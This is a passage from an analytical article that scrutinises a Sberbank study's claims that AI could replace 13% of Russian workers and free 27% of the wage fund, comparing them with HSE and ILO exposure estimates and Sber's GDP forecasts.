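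The 43 must also include some occupations that consist almost entirely of decisions or of physical work. In the best-paid tenth of the workforce, about 85% of tasks involve decisions, as Volkova (2026) reported in *AI Will Change the Russian Labour Market*, an article for the news agency Tatar-inform, so the share probably exceeds 90% in at least a few occupations there. Physical work probably makes up more than 90% of some manual jobs.

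All 433 occupations have a label, which is a better clue to the rule. If the authors had required one class to make up more than half of an occupation's tasks, some occupations would have had no such class and would have needed a fourth group or a second rule. The simplest rule that labels every occupation is to use its largest class of tasks. With three classes, a job could then count as replaceable when AI can do just over a third of its tasks. This rule is only a guess, and the authors may have used a more elaborate one, such as a score that gives some tasks more weight.

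Gmyrek and colleagues, who published the International Labour Organization's index in 2025, disclosed how they classified occupations. As Kapeliushnikov explains, they grouped occupations by the average score of their tasks and by how much the scores vary within the occupation. The variation distinguishes a job in which AI could do half of every task from one in which it could do half of the tasks completely and none of the others. Anyone can try different cut-offs with this index, which outsiders cannot do with the Sberbank study.

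### One job under three rules

An invented example shows how much the rule can matter. Suppose a clerk in a parcel office has 100 tasks, about the average on the Russian list. AI could do 45 of them alone and help with 25, and the other 30 are physical.

The first rule classifies a job by its largest class of tasks. Under the other two, a job is replaceable if the tasks AI could do alone reach a threshold. The job is assisted if its tasks reach the threshold only when those AI could help with are also counted. Otherwise it is outside AI's reach.

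| Rule | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Largest class | Replaceable | 45 is more than 25 or 30 |
| 50% threshold | Assisted | 45 is below 50, but 45 + 25 = 70 is above it |
| 90% threshold | Outside AI's reach | 70 is below 90 |

The clerk does the same work in every row, but under the strictest rule the job counts as outside AI's reach, even though AI could do nearly half the tasks on its own.

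Thresholds matter just as much with real data. Kapeliushnikov cites the American estimate by Eloundou and colleagues, who found that about 20% of workers were in occupations where language models could take on at least half of the tasks. With a threshold of at least a tenth of the tasks, the same data gave a figure of about 80%.

Labelling whole occupations also hides how much work AI could do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI could do half of the work in the replaceable occupations and a tenth of the work in all the others. That would equal 4.7 million jobs in the first group and 6.4 million in the second, or 15% of all employment. Counting everyone in a replaceable occupation overstates how much of that group's work AI could do, but it omits the work AI could do in other occupations. The total share of work AI could do may therefore be higher than 13%, even if every task was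 sorted correctly.

### How much depends on shop assistants

When an occupation's label changes, everyone in it moves to another group. For an occupation of average size, that would change the 13% figure by about 0.2 percentage points. Shop assistants are a much larger occupation, which probably explains why the replaceable occupations are on average 60% bigger than the assisted ones.

Kommersant does not say how many of the 9.4 million are shop assistants, but figures from Kapeliushnikov allow a rough estimate. Service and trade workers, who include cooks, hairdressers and security guards as well as shop staff, made up 15.4% of employment in 2025. In his data for 2019, 44.1% of these workers fall into a single band of AI risk, and so do 43.7% of all workers in wholesale and retail trade. Cooking, cutting hair and guarding are mostly physical, so shop assistants probably make up most of the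 service and trade workers in this band. If they make up all of them, they are 6.8% of the workforce, or about 5 million people.

This estimate could be off by a million or more in either direction. The true number is unlikely to be much above 7 million, because the largest of the 39 broader occupational groups in Kapeliushnikov's data, drivers and operators of mobile machinery, accounted for only about 10% of employment.

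The next table shows how the 13% would change if the study had labelled shop assistants as assisted, for three possible numbers of shop assistants.

| Shop assistants, millions | Share of the replaceable group | Replaceable share of all workers without them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 53% | 6.0% |
| 7 | 74% | 3.3% |

With the middle figure, moving shop assistants from the replaced group to the assisted group cuts the 13% by more than half. The 51% of workers whom AI would affect in some way stays the same, because it includes both groups. It would have risen to about 61%, however, if the authors had counted all drivers and machinery operators as assisted.

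Accountants are harder to count. Kapeliushnikov puts specialists in business and administration at almost 7% of employment in 2019, which would be about 5 million people, but that group also includes personnel, marketing and other specialists. The international classification divides accounting work into three levels, from qualified accountants to bookkeeping clerks, and press reports do not specify which levels the authors call replaceable.

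Job advertisements offer another rough guide. *Analysts Named the Most In-Demand Professions in Russia* (Gusenko, 2026) reports that sales consultants made up 7% of vacancies on HeadHunter and accountants 2%. Applied to the whole workforce, those shares would give 5.2 million shop assistants and 1.5 million accountants. The figure for shop assistants is close to the estimate from employment data, but partly by luck, because high turnover inflates the share of shop jobs in advertisements. Accountants tend to stay longer in a job, so 1.5 million is more likely to be too low than too high. There can't be many more than 4 million accountants, though, if shop assistants account for 5 million of the 9.4 million jobs.

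By these estimates, two occupations account for at least two-thirds of the people whom AI could supposedly replace. Ordinary office clerks add less than one might expect from the coverage. By Kapeliushnikov's figures, clerical workers made up 3.6% of employment in Russia in 2025, or about 2.6 million people, so even if AI replaced all of them, the total would be far below 13%.

### Counting the workers

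The estimate requires a headcount for each occupation, but press accounts do not give the source of these figures. The obvious candidate is Rosstat's labour force survey, which classifies people's jobs into the same detailed occupational groups. However, Kapeliushnikov notes that independent researchers have not had access to the survey's detailed occupational data since the early 2020s, which is why he used the 2019 survey.

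VNII Truda is a Labour Ministry institute, so it may have had access to newer data. If it did not, the study may also have used the 2019 survey. That would be acceptable for shop assistants, since the share of service and trade workers fell only from 15.7% to 15.4% between 2019 and 2025. It would be worse for office jobs, because the share of clerical workers grew by about a quarter, from 2.9% to 3.6%.

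Employers also report an occupation code to Russia's Social Fund when they hire someone. These records are more recent than the 2019 survey but leave out people who work informally, so they could not by themselves account for 73.6 million workers.

The most worrying possibility is that the study used job advertisements to divide official totals for broad groups of workers into detailed occupations. Shop jobs are advertised often because staff turnover is high, so this method would overstate shop assistants' share of service workers and push up the 13%. There is no evidence that the study did this, but a sentence naming the source of its occupation figures would rule it out.

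Even a good survey leaves some doubt about who counts as a shop assistant. The international classification has separate groups for shop sales assistants, cashiers and shelf fillers, but in many Russian shops one person does all three jobs. A survey coder has to put that person in one group. Whoever sorted the 19 million advertisements had to do the same from the employer's description, and may have chosen a different group. The study could then have matched a list of tasks written mainly for cashiers with a headcount that includes many people who mostly stack shelves.

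### The exposure index

The study's exposure scores cover nine parts of the economy. Kommersant calls these "groups of occupations", but the ones it names are sectors. Finance scores 0.60, IT and communications 0.54, science and professional services 0.50, construction and mining 0.30, and agriculture 0.26.

The press accounts give no formula for the index. The index is unlikely to be just the share of tasks that AI could do or help with, because then 40% of the tasks in finance would be physical. It probably gives more weight to tasks that AI could do alone than to tasks it could only help with.

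Suppose they count the first kind as 1, the second as a half and physical tasks as 0. Two invented departments could then have the same score as finance:

- In a lending department, AI could do 20% of the tasks alone and help with the other 80%. The score is 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.60.
- In a records department, AI could do 60% of the tasks alone, and the other 40% are physical. The score is 0.60 + 0 = 0.60.

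If the label depends on the largest class, the lending staff count as assisted and the records staff as replaceable. With a score of 0.60, therefore, anywhere from none to most of the workers in finance could belong to the 13%.

Kapeliushnikov's own index shows the same problem with real workers. An average can come from many jobs with middling scores or from a mixture of high and low ones. Education and the hotel and restaurant trade both average 0.28, but 4.7% of workers in education are in occupations at high risk from AI, compared with 16.3% in hotels and restaurants. Public administration and trade are also nearly level, at 0.35 and 0.36, but about a third of workers in public administration face what he calls significant risk, compared with 71% in trade.

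The five scores reported in the press don't include one for trade. It presumably scored no higher than 0.50, since other sectors took the top three places, even though shops probably employ more than half of the replaceable workers. Someone who used the index to find those workers would start with banks, which employ far fewer people than shops.

The lowest scores are well above zero, partly because farms and building firms also employ accountants and managers, but many manual jobs must also include tasks that AI could do or help with. The study classifies 208 occupations as outside AI's reach. Even if the roughly 43 occupations dominated by one class of task were all among them, at least a tenth of the tasks in the remaining 165 or so would not be physical. Under the study's rule, AI could do those tasks or help with them, so these 36.3 million people are more accurately described as working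 in mainly physical jobs than as unaffected by AI.

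## Where the claimed saving of 27% of wages comes from

The Sberbank study estimates the possible saving at 27% of the national wage fund, about twice the 13% share of workers it estimates AI could replace. Replacing those workers would save that much only if they earned about twice the average wage. They earn less than that, and on the published figures probably well below the average, so most of the claimed saving has to come from people who keep their jobs.

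### Which pay levels AI would affect

Jobs that pay between 62,000 and 75,000 rubles a month are the easiest to automate, according to Meduza's summary. AI can't do 76% of the work in lower-paid jobs, while it could make 85% of tasks in higher-paid jobs more efficient.

Kommersant reports that automatable tasks cluster in jobs from the second-lowest pay group up. The groups may be tenths of the workforce, because Tatar-inform gave a figure of about 85% for decision tasks in the best-paid tenth. If Meduza's 85% is the same number, "higher pay levels" is too broad. Many lorry drivers and miners earn more than 75,000 rubles, and the study puts drivers entirely beyond AI's reach. The 76% may likewise describe only the lowest-paid group.

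Kommersant describes the workers whose jobs AI would partly automate as medium-skilled, but they are not especially well paid. The wage fund averages about 103,000 rubles a month for each of the 73.6 million workers, so jobs in this band pay 60–73% of the average. Very high salaries raise the average, though, so pay in this band may be closer to what a typical Russian earns than those percentages imply.

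The mix of tasks at each pay level explains most of the pattern. Cleaners and labourers, at the bottom of the scale, do mainly physical work. Department heads and senior engineers, near the top, spend much of their time making decisions. Employers pay more for this because mistakes are expensive and fewer people can make the decisions well. Bookkeepers, executive assistants and cashiers, in between, enter, check and pass on records by set procedures. Most of those records are already in a computer, so software can process them.

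The pattern also follows partly from the sorting rule. Because the Sberbank study counts no decision as work for AI alone, well-paid jobs full of decisions had little chance of being classed as automatable. If the study had classed routine loan approvals as automatable, some of the automation would have shifted to better-paid jobs.

### What "freeing up" wages means

Kommersant writes that AI would let employers "save" more than a quarter of the wage bill. Meduza, which gives the exact share of 27%, writes that AI would save employees time and let employers "free up" the money. Meduza's wording is more careful, because AI can free an hour of a clerk's time without the employer paying any less in wages. The 27% is probably the value, at current wages, of the hours that AI could save, although nobody has published the formula.

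Twenty-seven per cent of 91 trillion rubles is 24.6 trillion, which the press rounds to 25 trillion. That is about 12% of Russia's 2025 gross domestic product (GDP), which Nikolaev (2026) gives as 214.3 trillion rubles in *Sberbank Estimated GenAI's Contribution to Russia's Economic Growth by 2030*. The article describes an October forecast by the same Sber research centre that generative AI will add 2.8% to 9.8% of GDP, or 6 to 21 trillion rubles, by 2030. That range is the total effect over the whole period, including the effect on related industries, yet a yearly saving of 25 trillion is larger than even the top of it. The two figures measure different things, but the 25 trillion seems to be based on far wider use of AI than the bank expects by 2030.

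Kommersant attributes the saving to a "baseline scenario", which implies that the study included others, but the press accounts do not describe them. The scenarios may differ in the same way as the estimates in the October forecast, whose range Isakov said depended on how fast the technology spreads and how quickly companies can reorganise work. The low end of that range assumes that companies carry out about 30% of the automation that is technically possible. The baseline in the job-task study must assume a higher share. If 25 trillion were only 30% of what AI could save, the full amount would be 83 trillion, or over 90% of all wages, even though the study predicts that AI will not affect half of the workforce.

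### How much could come from replaceable workers

A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that replacing workers would provide at most about a third of the claimed saving of 25 trillion rubles. It assumes that all 9.4 million replaceable workers earn between 62,000 and 75,000 rubles a month, that AI takes over all of their work, and that employers stop paying them. The saving would then be 7.0 to 8.5 trillion rubles a year, or 8–9% of the wage fund. The other 16.5 to 18 trillion would have to come from jobs that continue.

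The first assumption is the weakest. Automatable tasks cluster in the band, but some replaceable workers, such as experienced accountants in Moscow, surely earn more. Russian job advertisements also often quote take-home pay, while a wage fund normally counts pay before tax. If the band came from advertisements, adding back income tax at 13% would raise the range to 8.0–9.7 trillion.

The conclusion holds despite both problems. Even if replaceable workers earned the overall average of 103,000 rubles a month, their pay would come to 11.6 trillion a year, still less than half of the claimed saving. To account for all of it, they would each have to earn more than 220,000 rubles a month, and very few shop assistants earn that much.

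The second assumption, that AI takes over all of these people's work, errs in the opposite direction, since shop assistants would still have to fill shelves. Kommersant says that the saving comes partly from automating "part of the functions" of medium-skilled specialists, which suggests that the study counted only the pay for those functions. In that case, even more of the 25 trillion must come from elsewhere.

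The rest of the saving probably comes from the assisted group, but the press accounts do not give that group's pay, so the next table uses three invented averages for it. The table puts the pay of replaceable workers at 7.7 trillion rubles, the middle of the range, and assumes that the remaining 17.3 trillion of the saving comes from the 27.9 million assisted workers.

| Assumed average pay of assisted workers, rubles a month | Their total pay, trillion rubles a year | Share of their paid time AI must save | Average pay left for workers outside AI's reach, rubles a month |
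|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 33.5 | 52% | 114,000 |
| 130,000 | 43.5 | 40% | 91,000 |
| 160,000 | 53.6 | 32% | 68,000 |

The top row is unlikely, because it has guards and labourers earning more on average than managers and doctors. In the other two rows, AI has to save assisted workers roughly a third to two-fifths of their paid time, which is a large saving for a group that includes surgeons and primary school teachers. The saving needed per worker falls to about a fifth if it is spread over everyone outside the replaceable group, but then much of it would have to come from drivers, guards and labourers, who are supposed to be unaffected by AI.

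Kommersant attributes this second part of the saving to the higher productivity of the specialists' managers. Managers alone cannot account for it, because 17.3 trillion rubles is the entire annual pay of 7.2 million people earning 200,000 rubles a month, or nearly one Russian worker in ten.

The study must also rely on an assumption about how much time AI saves on each assisted task, but that figure has not appeared in the press and cannot be worked out from the figures that have. For example, suppose AI has to save 40% of the time in an assisted job. If the worker spends 25% of the week on tasks AI can do alone and 60% on assisted tasks, AI needs to shorten the assisted tasks by only 25%. If the shares are 10% and 75%, it has to shorten them by 40%.

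Sber has published much higher numbers for its own products. Vedyakhin said in July 2026 that GigaCowork had made document processing 80% faster and saved an employee up to 81.5% of working time, NewsProm.ru reported. These are a seller's results for routine steps in selected projects, so they are weak evidence of how much faster an engineer will make a decision.

### From saved time to saved money

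If AI saves each of ten payroll clerks a fifth of the week, their employer can keep eight of them, pay all ten for four days instead of five, or give them 25% more work for the same wages. Only the first two options reduce the wage bill. The third may be worth more to the company, but the gain appears in its sales.

Saved time is harder to turn into saved wages when it is scattered. If ten schools each have one bookkeeper who saves a fifth of the week, the total is the same two jobs, but no school can do without its bookkeeper unless the schools first set up a shared bookkeeping office. A teacher who marks homework in half the time still has to be in the classroom for every lesson.

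Managers are an even worse source of savings. A shop manager who gets the weekly sales report in ten minutes instead of two hours still has to run the shop, usually on a fixed salary. The spare time goes to training staff, dealing with complaints or leaving on time. To cut the payroll, the retail chain would have to reorganise and put one manager in charge of two shops, which works only if the shops are close together. Some companies will do this, but somebody senior has to make that decision separately, and carrying it out often requires the cooperation of the managers who would lose their posts.

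Employers can keep freed workers on the payroll. In September 2026, Gref was looking for new businesses to occupy the people AI frees up at Sber, according to SIA.RU. Two days before the job-task study appeared, Vedomosti reported that the bank expected AI to add up to 1.4 percentage points to annual GDP growth and perhaps double productivity growth. Adding that extra output to the 25 trillion would involve double-counting, because much of it would have to come from the same saved hours.

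A saving for one employer may also not be a saving for the whole country. If a bank dismisses a clerk and a warehouse hires her at the same wage, the bank saves money but Russia's wage fund stays the same. The national total falls only if people are out of work, work fewer paid hours or earn less. With unemployment at 2.2%, many dismissed workers would probably move to other employers, so the national wage fund would fall much less than the savings reported by individual companies suggest.

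Pay per worker can also change. In an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, *How much of your job will AI take over?*, McKay (2026) reports that wages rise on average in occupations where machines take over some tasks. Some workers also switch occupations to make better use of their skills. An employer who keeps eight of the ten payroll clerks may therefore have to pay them more, which a calculation at current wages leaves out.

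Larisa Smirnykh, an economist at HSE, found that AI reduced the number of employees in small and large Russian companies but increased it in medium-sized ones, according to HSE's *Artificial Intelligence Transforms Employment in Russian Companies*.

The savings companies report are still small compared with 25 trillion rubles. Prime's *AI Helped One in Four Businesses Save 1 to 5 Million Rubles* (2026) reports on another Sber study, which found that AI had saved one in four Russian businesses 1 to 5 million rubles over the past year. That would pay one to four employees the average wage for a year. Five million businesses would each have to save 5 million rubles to reach 25 trillion.

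Veronika Vasilyeva, who leads operational consulting at Sber, is blunter about this than the bank is in its forecasts. In her slides for IT directors, *What an IT Director Should Demand from the Business Before Launching AI Initiatives* (2026), she writes that AI use is growing faster than its confirmed economic effect. She cites a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 39% of respondents linked AI to at least some effect on their company's operating profit, and most of those put the effect below 5%. Vasilyeva wants companies to agree on a starting figure, a target and a person responsible for the result before they launch an AI initiative; without a starting figure, a company can't tell whether saving hours also saved it money.

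### Costs and side effects

The press accounts mention no deduction for the cost of AI, so the 25 trillion is probably a gross figure. Employers would have to pay for software, computing power, connections to their existing systems, and people to check the results. These costs recur every year and could cancel out the saving on a low-paid job but not on a well-paid one.

Severance pay is a smaller problem. Russian law generally entitles redundant employees to a month's average pay, and some who stay out of work get up to two months more. Severance for all 9.4 million replaceable workers would cost 0.6 to 1.9 trillion rubles, assuming pay at the middle of the band. Employers would pay it once, while the saving of 7 to 8.5 trillion rubles would recur every year.

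The estimate understates what employers would save because it leaves out social insurance contributions, which a wage fund does not normally include. Employers pay these on top of wages, generally at 30% up to a ceiling, so cutting 100 rubles of wages can save an employer as much as 130.

If wages fell by 25 trillion rubles, the state would lose those contributions and more than 3 trillion rubles a year in income tax at the basic 13% rate. Households would also have less to spend. A single shop can replace its cashiers without losing many sales, because few of its customers worked there, but if employers across the country cut wages by a quarter, their customers would largely be the people whose pay they had cut. Lower prices, or spending by the owners of more profitable companies, could make up for some of the lost sales, but employers could not count on keeping the full 25 trillion as profit.

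## How much of the possible automation would pay

Even where AI can do a task, using it may cost more than paying the person who does the task now. The job-task study apparently doesn't consider this. The office-work study accounts for it and concludes that AI could do work that takes up 57.2% of office workers' time, but would probably save only 14.9% of their time by 2035.

### The office-work study

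The analysts examined more than 10,000 tasks typical of 16 groups of occupations, Prime reports. AI could take on work such as preparing documents, doing calculations and processing information. The analysts then calculated three scenarios for 2035, accounting for how the technology might develop and how fast companies might adopt it. The hours and the last column in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

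| | Share of office time | Hours in a 40-hour week | Share of what AI could take on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could take on | 57.2% | 22.9 | 100% |
| Saved by 2035, maximum scenario | 35.6% | 14.2 | 62% |
| Saved by 2035, baseline scenario | 14.9% | 6.0 | 26% |
| Saved by 2035, conservative scenario | 2.2% | 0.9 | 4% |

The maximum is 16 times the conservative figure, so the result depends heavily on the assumptions. The press has reported neither the assumptions nor the authors' names. If checking the AI's work takes a tenth of the time the task used to take, companies reach 14.9% by handing over 29% of the work that AI could do. If checking takes half the time the task used to take, they have to hand over 52% to reach the same figure.

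The baseline is far below the saving of up to 81.5% that NewsProm.ru reported for selected GigaCowork projects.

If the baseline's 26% also applied to the 9.4 million replaceable workers in the job-task study, AI would take over the equivalent of 2.4 million jobs by 2035, or about 3% of employment instead of 13%. This only illustrates how much the cost of automation could lower the estimate, because most of those workers seem to be shop staff, and the costs of automating a shop are different.

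The 57.2% figure may be too low for 2035. If the analysts judged tasks by what AI can do in 2026, this upper limit will rise as models improve, and even the maximum scenario could be an underestimate.

### When handing over a task pays

Sber's analysts explain that some tasks AI can do are not worth giving to it, because the employer has to pay for running the model and for the time a person spends checking the result. In its simplest form, the condition is:

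**cost of the AI + checking time × wage < time to do the task by hand × wage**

Checking time here includes giving the AI its instructions and correcting its mistakes.

A clerk in the middle of the pay band that Meduza gives for the jobs easiest to automate earns about 69,000 rubles a month, or roughly 7 rubles a minute. Suppose the clerk needs 12 minutes to compare a supplier's invoice with the order and enter it in the accounts, which costs the employer 84 rubles, and an AI agent does the same for 6 rubles.

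If the clerk spends two minutes checking only the totals, the invoice costs 20 rubles and the employer saves 64. Comparing every line takes eight minutes, which raises the cost to 62 rubles and cuts the saving to 22. If the clerk doesn't trust the agent and goes through the whole invoice again, that takes the original 12 minutes and the cost rises to 90 rubles, so the employer loses money even though the AI made no mistakes. The employer breaks even at just over 11 minutes of checking.

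An employer can also check only some of the invoices. Spending eight minutes checking one invoice in ten lowers the average cost to about 12 rubles per invoice, 50 less than checking them all, but nine-tenths of the errors get through. At a failure rate of 1.4%, the figure Signal65 measured for Claude Fable 5.1 on similar office jobs, the employer would miss about 13 bad invoices in every thousand. Spot checks are therefore cheaper as long as a missed error costs less than about 4,000 rubles on average. A misspelt address costs less than that, but paying a supplier twice could cost far more unless the supplier returns the money.

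Sber's finance director, Taras Skvortsov, makes a similar distinction. He said on 25 November 2026 that there was no universal list of decisions that companies could hand over entirely to AI. According to Prime, he said to consider how accurate the system is at the particular task, how much harm a mistake would do, and whether anyone can reverse the decision. He would let an algorithm act alone where mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo. He wants a named person to stay responsible where a mistake is irreversible and affects someone's income, job or access to services. This would mean employers keep paying for checks on such decisions even if skipping them would be cheaper.

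Russia's lower wages also make the condition harder to meet. At about 80 rubles to the dollar, an AI run that costs one dollar has to save the clerk in the example more than 11 minutes. The same run only needs to save about 2.7 minutes for an American clerk who earns $22 an hour. Some automation that pays in the United States will therefore not pay in Russia, at least until AI gets cheaper.

### Cheaper AI and expensive checking

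In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The next table applies that rate to the invoice, starting from an invented price of 80 rubles. Each entry is the total cost in rubles, and doing the task by hand still costs 84.

| Price of the AI per invoice | 2-minute check | 8-minute check | 12-minute check |
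|---|---|---|---|
| 80 rubles | 94 | 136 | 164 |
| 6 rubles, one year later | 20 | 62 | 90 |
| 0.5 rubles, two years later | 14.5 | 56.5 | 84.5 |

At 80 rubles, the AI is too expensive even with the two-minute check. After one year of falling prices, it saves money with either of the shorter checks. A second year of falling prices saves less than 6 rubles more, because almost all of the remaining cost is the clerk's time. With a 12-minute check, the AI would not save money even if it were free.

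Companies' AI bills will fall more slowly than Epoch's figure suggests. The 13-fold rate applies to a fixed level of performance, but many companies switch to better models as they come out and give them longer jobs. An agent that spends half an hour working across several programs uses far more computing power than a chatbot answering one question. Still, three years at Epoch's rate would cut the cost of today's performance about 2,200-fold. For tasks that AI can already do, the price of running it should therefore account for very little of the gap between 57.2% and 14.9% by 2035. Most of the gap would have to come from checking AI's output and from companies being slow to change how they work.

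The cost of checking depends on wages, which usually rise, and on how fast people can read. It also varies a lot between tasks. A bookkeeper can confirm in seconds that a set of entries adds up to the bank balance, but somebody has to read a 50-page contract to find out whether a summary left out an important clause. Better models can make each mistake harder to find, because a wrong answer may look professional. People also tend to check less carefully after a long run of good results.

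As models make fewer mistakes, employers can check a smaller sample of their work. Software can link each number in a report to its source document, so a check that used to take ten minutes takes two. A second model can review the first one's work, although both may miss the same mistakes. By 2035, checking costs will probably fall a good deal for routine paperwork, but much less for work where a mistake is expensive. The conservative scenario, in which AI saves an office worker 53 minutes a week nine years from now, looks too pessimistic unless Russian companies barely adopt the technology.

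### Chips and models in Russia

Russian employers will not get the full benefit of falling AI prices. The United States and the European Union have banned exports of advanced chips to Russia since 2022, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, closed its Russian business that year. Some chips still reach Russia through intermediaries, at higher prices. Russian companies also lack access to the leading American models, so they rely mainly on domestic and downloadable ones.

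Companies in Russia can get part of the price decline through downloadable models. When developers match last year's performance with a much smaller model, a company can run it on the chips it already has. It gains less from the rest of the decline, which comes from newer, more efficient chips.

Many companies also refuse to send their data to an outside service. The consultancy Strategy Partners (2026) reports in *Corporate AI in Russia* that 79% of industrial companies ban public generative-AI services. A company that runs a model on its own servers pays for them whether or not anyone uses them. If the servers cost 10 million rubles a year, a company with a million tasks a year pays 10 rubles per task, but a company with 50,000 pays 200. In the invoice example, the larger company would save money with a two-minute check, while the smaller one would lose money even with no checking.

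Sber's economists treat computing power as a constraint. Their October study, *The Economics of GenAI*, distinguishes companies that use AI for separate tasks from those that reorganise whole processes around it. Sostav.ru's *Generative AI Could Add up to 9.8% to Russian GDP by 2030* (2026) reports that the first approach would keep productivity growth below 1.5% a year and the second would raise it above that. The second approach requires computing power, electricity, data and trained staff. Russian AI developers also rely on domestic capital, most of it within a few large corporate groups, and sell to a smaller home market than their American and Chinese competitors do.

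### From office hours to GDP

Sber values the baseline saving of 14.9% of office time at 10.1 trillion rubles a year by 2035, or about 4% of GDP in 2025 prices. This is about 40% of the 25 trillion rubles in wages that employers could free up, according to the job-task study.

The 10.1 trillion rubles is still too large to be just office workers' pay. If 14.9% of their time is worth that much, all of it is worth 68 trillion, three-quarters of everything Russian employers pay in wages. The analysts probably valued an hour at what a worker produces in it. GDP per worker was about 2.9 million rubles in 2025, so 68 trillion would be the output of about 23 million office workers, which is believable. At the average wage, 14.9% of their time would be worth only 4.3 trillion.

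Companies therefore have to turn the saved hours into extra output to get the full 10.1 trillion. Sber says they can use the time for harder tasks, new products and better customer service. Some will, but extra office output has value only if customers want to buy it.

The same analysts estimate that investment in AI and computing infrastructure could raise the effect on GDP to 8.4%. The extra 4.4% would be about 11 trillion rubles in an economy of the size they seem to expect in 2035. Spending on AI alone seems unlikely to provide that much, since Strategy Partners expects Russia's whole generative-AI market to reach 778 billion rubles in 2030. GDP excludes imports, so buying an imported chip adds nothing to it. The 8.4% presumably includes gains that the new infrastructure would bring to the rest of the economy.

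AI can help a company in ways that have little to do with saving staff time. Gref expected AI to bring the bank 550 billion rubles in 2026, according to Interfax's *Sberbank expects to make 550 bln rubles from implementing AI solutions* (2025). That would pay the average Russian wage to about 445,000 people, more than the bank employs. Gref attributed part of it to personalised offers, pricing and lower credit risk. Some of these gains would also add to GDP, but using AI to win a customer from a rival only moves income from one bank to another.

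### Sber's growth forecasts

Skvortsov said in the same November speech that AI could add up to 1.4 percentage points to annual GDP growth. At that maximum rate, compounded over nine years, GDP in 2035 would be about 13% larger than without AI. The match with 13% of workers is a coincidence. This GDP gain is more than three times the 4% in the office-work study, which Sber presented two days later.

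The bank had already published several other forecasts in 2026. In June, one of its senior managing directors estimated that AI could raise Russia's potential growth from 1.5% a year to 2–2.5%, Prime reported. Gref told Vesti in September that the effect would be up to 1% of GDP until 2030 and about 0.5% a year after that. In October, Sber's Centre for Macroeconomic Research estimated a gain of 2.8% to 9.8% by 2030. The table converts these forecasts to the same dates, with annual effects starting in 2027.

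| Forecast | Extra GDP by 2030 | Extra GDP by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior managing director, June | 2–4% | 5–9% |
| Gref, September | up to 1% | about 3.5% |
| Centre for Macroeconomic Research, October | 2.8–9.8% | not given |
| Skvortsov, November | up to 6% | up to 13% |
| Office-work study, November | not given | 4%, or up to 8.4% with investment |

Differences in scope explain part of the gap between 4% and 13%. The office-work study leaves out what AI could do in factories, on farms and in transport. In July, Vedomosti reported on Sber productivity research that covered robots as well as AI and linked growth to a more efficient allocation of resources. If Skvortsov's estimate draws on that research, some of his 1.4 points come from robots and from workers and capital moving to more productive companies.

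But scope cannot be the whole explanation, because estimates for generative AI alone are almost as high. The Centre calculated in August that large-scale adoption of generative AI could add 1.2 percentage points to productivity growth, Kommersant reported. It would most affect sales managers, software developers, accountants, marketing specialists and call-centre staff, most of whom work in offices.

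The words "up to" probably matter more, because Skvortsov gave a maximum and the 4% is a baseline estimate. In the maximum scenario, AI saves 2.4 times as much office time as in the baseline. If the GDP effect grew in proportion, it would be roughly 9.6%. Adding the 4.4% from investment would bring the total to 14%, slightly more than Skvortsov's 13%.

Timing could also close most of the gap. If AI's contribution rises steadily and reaches 1.4 points only in 2035, GDP ends up about 7% larger, within the range of the office-work study. A steady rise seems more realistic than a jump to 1.4 points in 2027, since most companies still have to reorganise their work.

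The forecasts for 2030 are harder to reconcile. In September, Gref put the contribution to GDP at 1% at most. A month later, his own economists' lowest estimate was 2.8%, almost three times as much, even though it covered only generative AI. Mulko (2026) reports in *Sber Estimated GenAI's Potential Contribution to Russia's GDP* that Isakov, the Centre's head, linked the 2.8% to companies automating some tasks without changing how they work. Gref may have meant only direct effects, while the Centre also counted effects on related industries, but nobody at Sber has explained the difference.

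The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, made an even lower forecast in 2025. It expected AI to raise US productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. That now looks too low because AI has advanced so fast since then. But Sber's baseline for Russian offices alone is more than twice as high, even though Russia has lower wages to save and worse access to chips and leading models.

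## How other estimates for Russia compare

Other Russian institutions have also estimated how many jobs AI could affect, and one set of results nearly matches Sber's. Rostislav Kapeliushnikov of HSE found in May 2026 that 12.0% of Russian jobs are at high risk from AI and 49.0% are at none. In Sber's job-task study, 12.8% of workers are replaceable and 49.3% are outside AI's reach. The two studies mostly place different workers in these groups, so the similar percentages don't confirm each other.

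### How the HSE estimate works

Kapeliushnikov used existing job scores from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, which had produced them with NASK, a Polish state research institute. Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and jobs*, started from a Polish list of nearly 30,000 tasks. They asked 1,640 workers how far AI could do particular tasks and collected 52,558 ratings of 2,861 tasks, or about 18 per task. Experts then answered the same questions and discussed the results over several rounds.

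The researchers used two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini, to reconcile the workers' answers with the experts'. The resulting scores for about 3,000 tasks in the international classification of occupations range from 0 (AI cannot do the task) to 100 (AI can do all of it). Combining a job's task scores gives its exposure on a scale from 0 to 1. Kapeliushnikov attached these scores to the occupations in Rosstat's 2019 labour force survey, which gave him about 496,000 observations.

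The average Russian job scores 0.30. Kapeliushnikov takes this to mean, very roughly, that AI could do a third of the tasks in the Russian labour market. The next table shows how jobs fall into the ILO's six risk bands.

| Band | Share of jobs | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Considerable | 11.2% | 12.0% |
| Moderate | 6.5% | 18.5% |
| Low | 12.8% | 31.3% |
| Minimal | 19.7% | 51.0% |
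| None | 49.0% | 100% |

Kapeliushnikov calls the top two bands "high risk" and the top four "significant risk". The second label is too strong for two-fifths of the jobs it covers, which are in the low band. He uses the top band to estimate how many jobs AI could take over completely, and thinks that even the resulting 0.8% is probably too high.

Using job data from 2019 has little effect on the results. Kapeliushnikov estimates that changes in the mix of jobs had raised average exposure to 0.34 by 2025, but this looks like a mistake, because his averages for the nine broad occupational groups give only 0.30 with the 2025 mix. The same calculation for the risk bands raises the high-risk share from 12.0% to 13.7% and the very-high-risk share to 1.0%.

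Nina Kuzmina, deputy head of Russia's main trade union federation, told a parliamentary round table on 30 November 2026 that AI could fully replace about 1% of jobs and automate some tasks for about 30% of workers, according to Lenta.ru's *Russian Trade Unions Saw No Threat to Jobs in AI* (2026). These figures are so close to HSE's that she was probably relying on HSE, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence.

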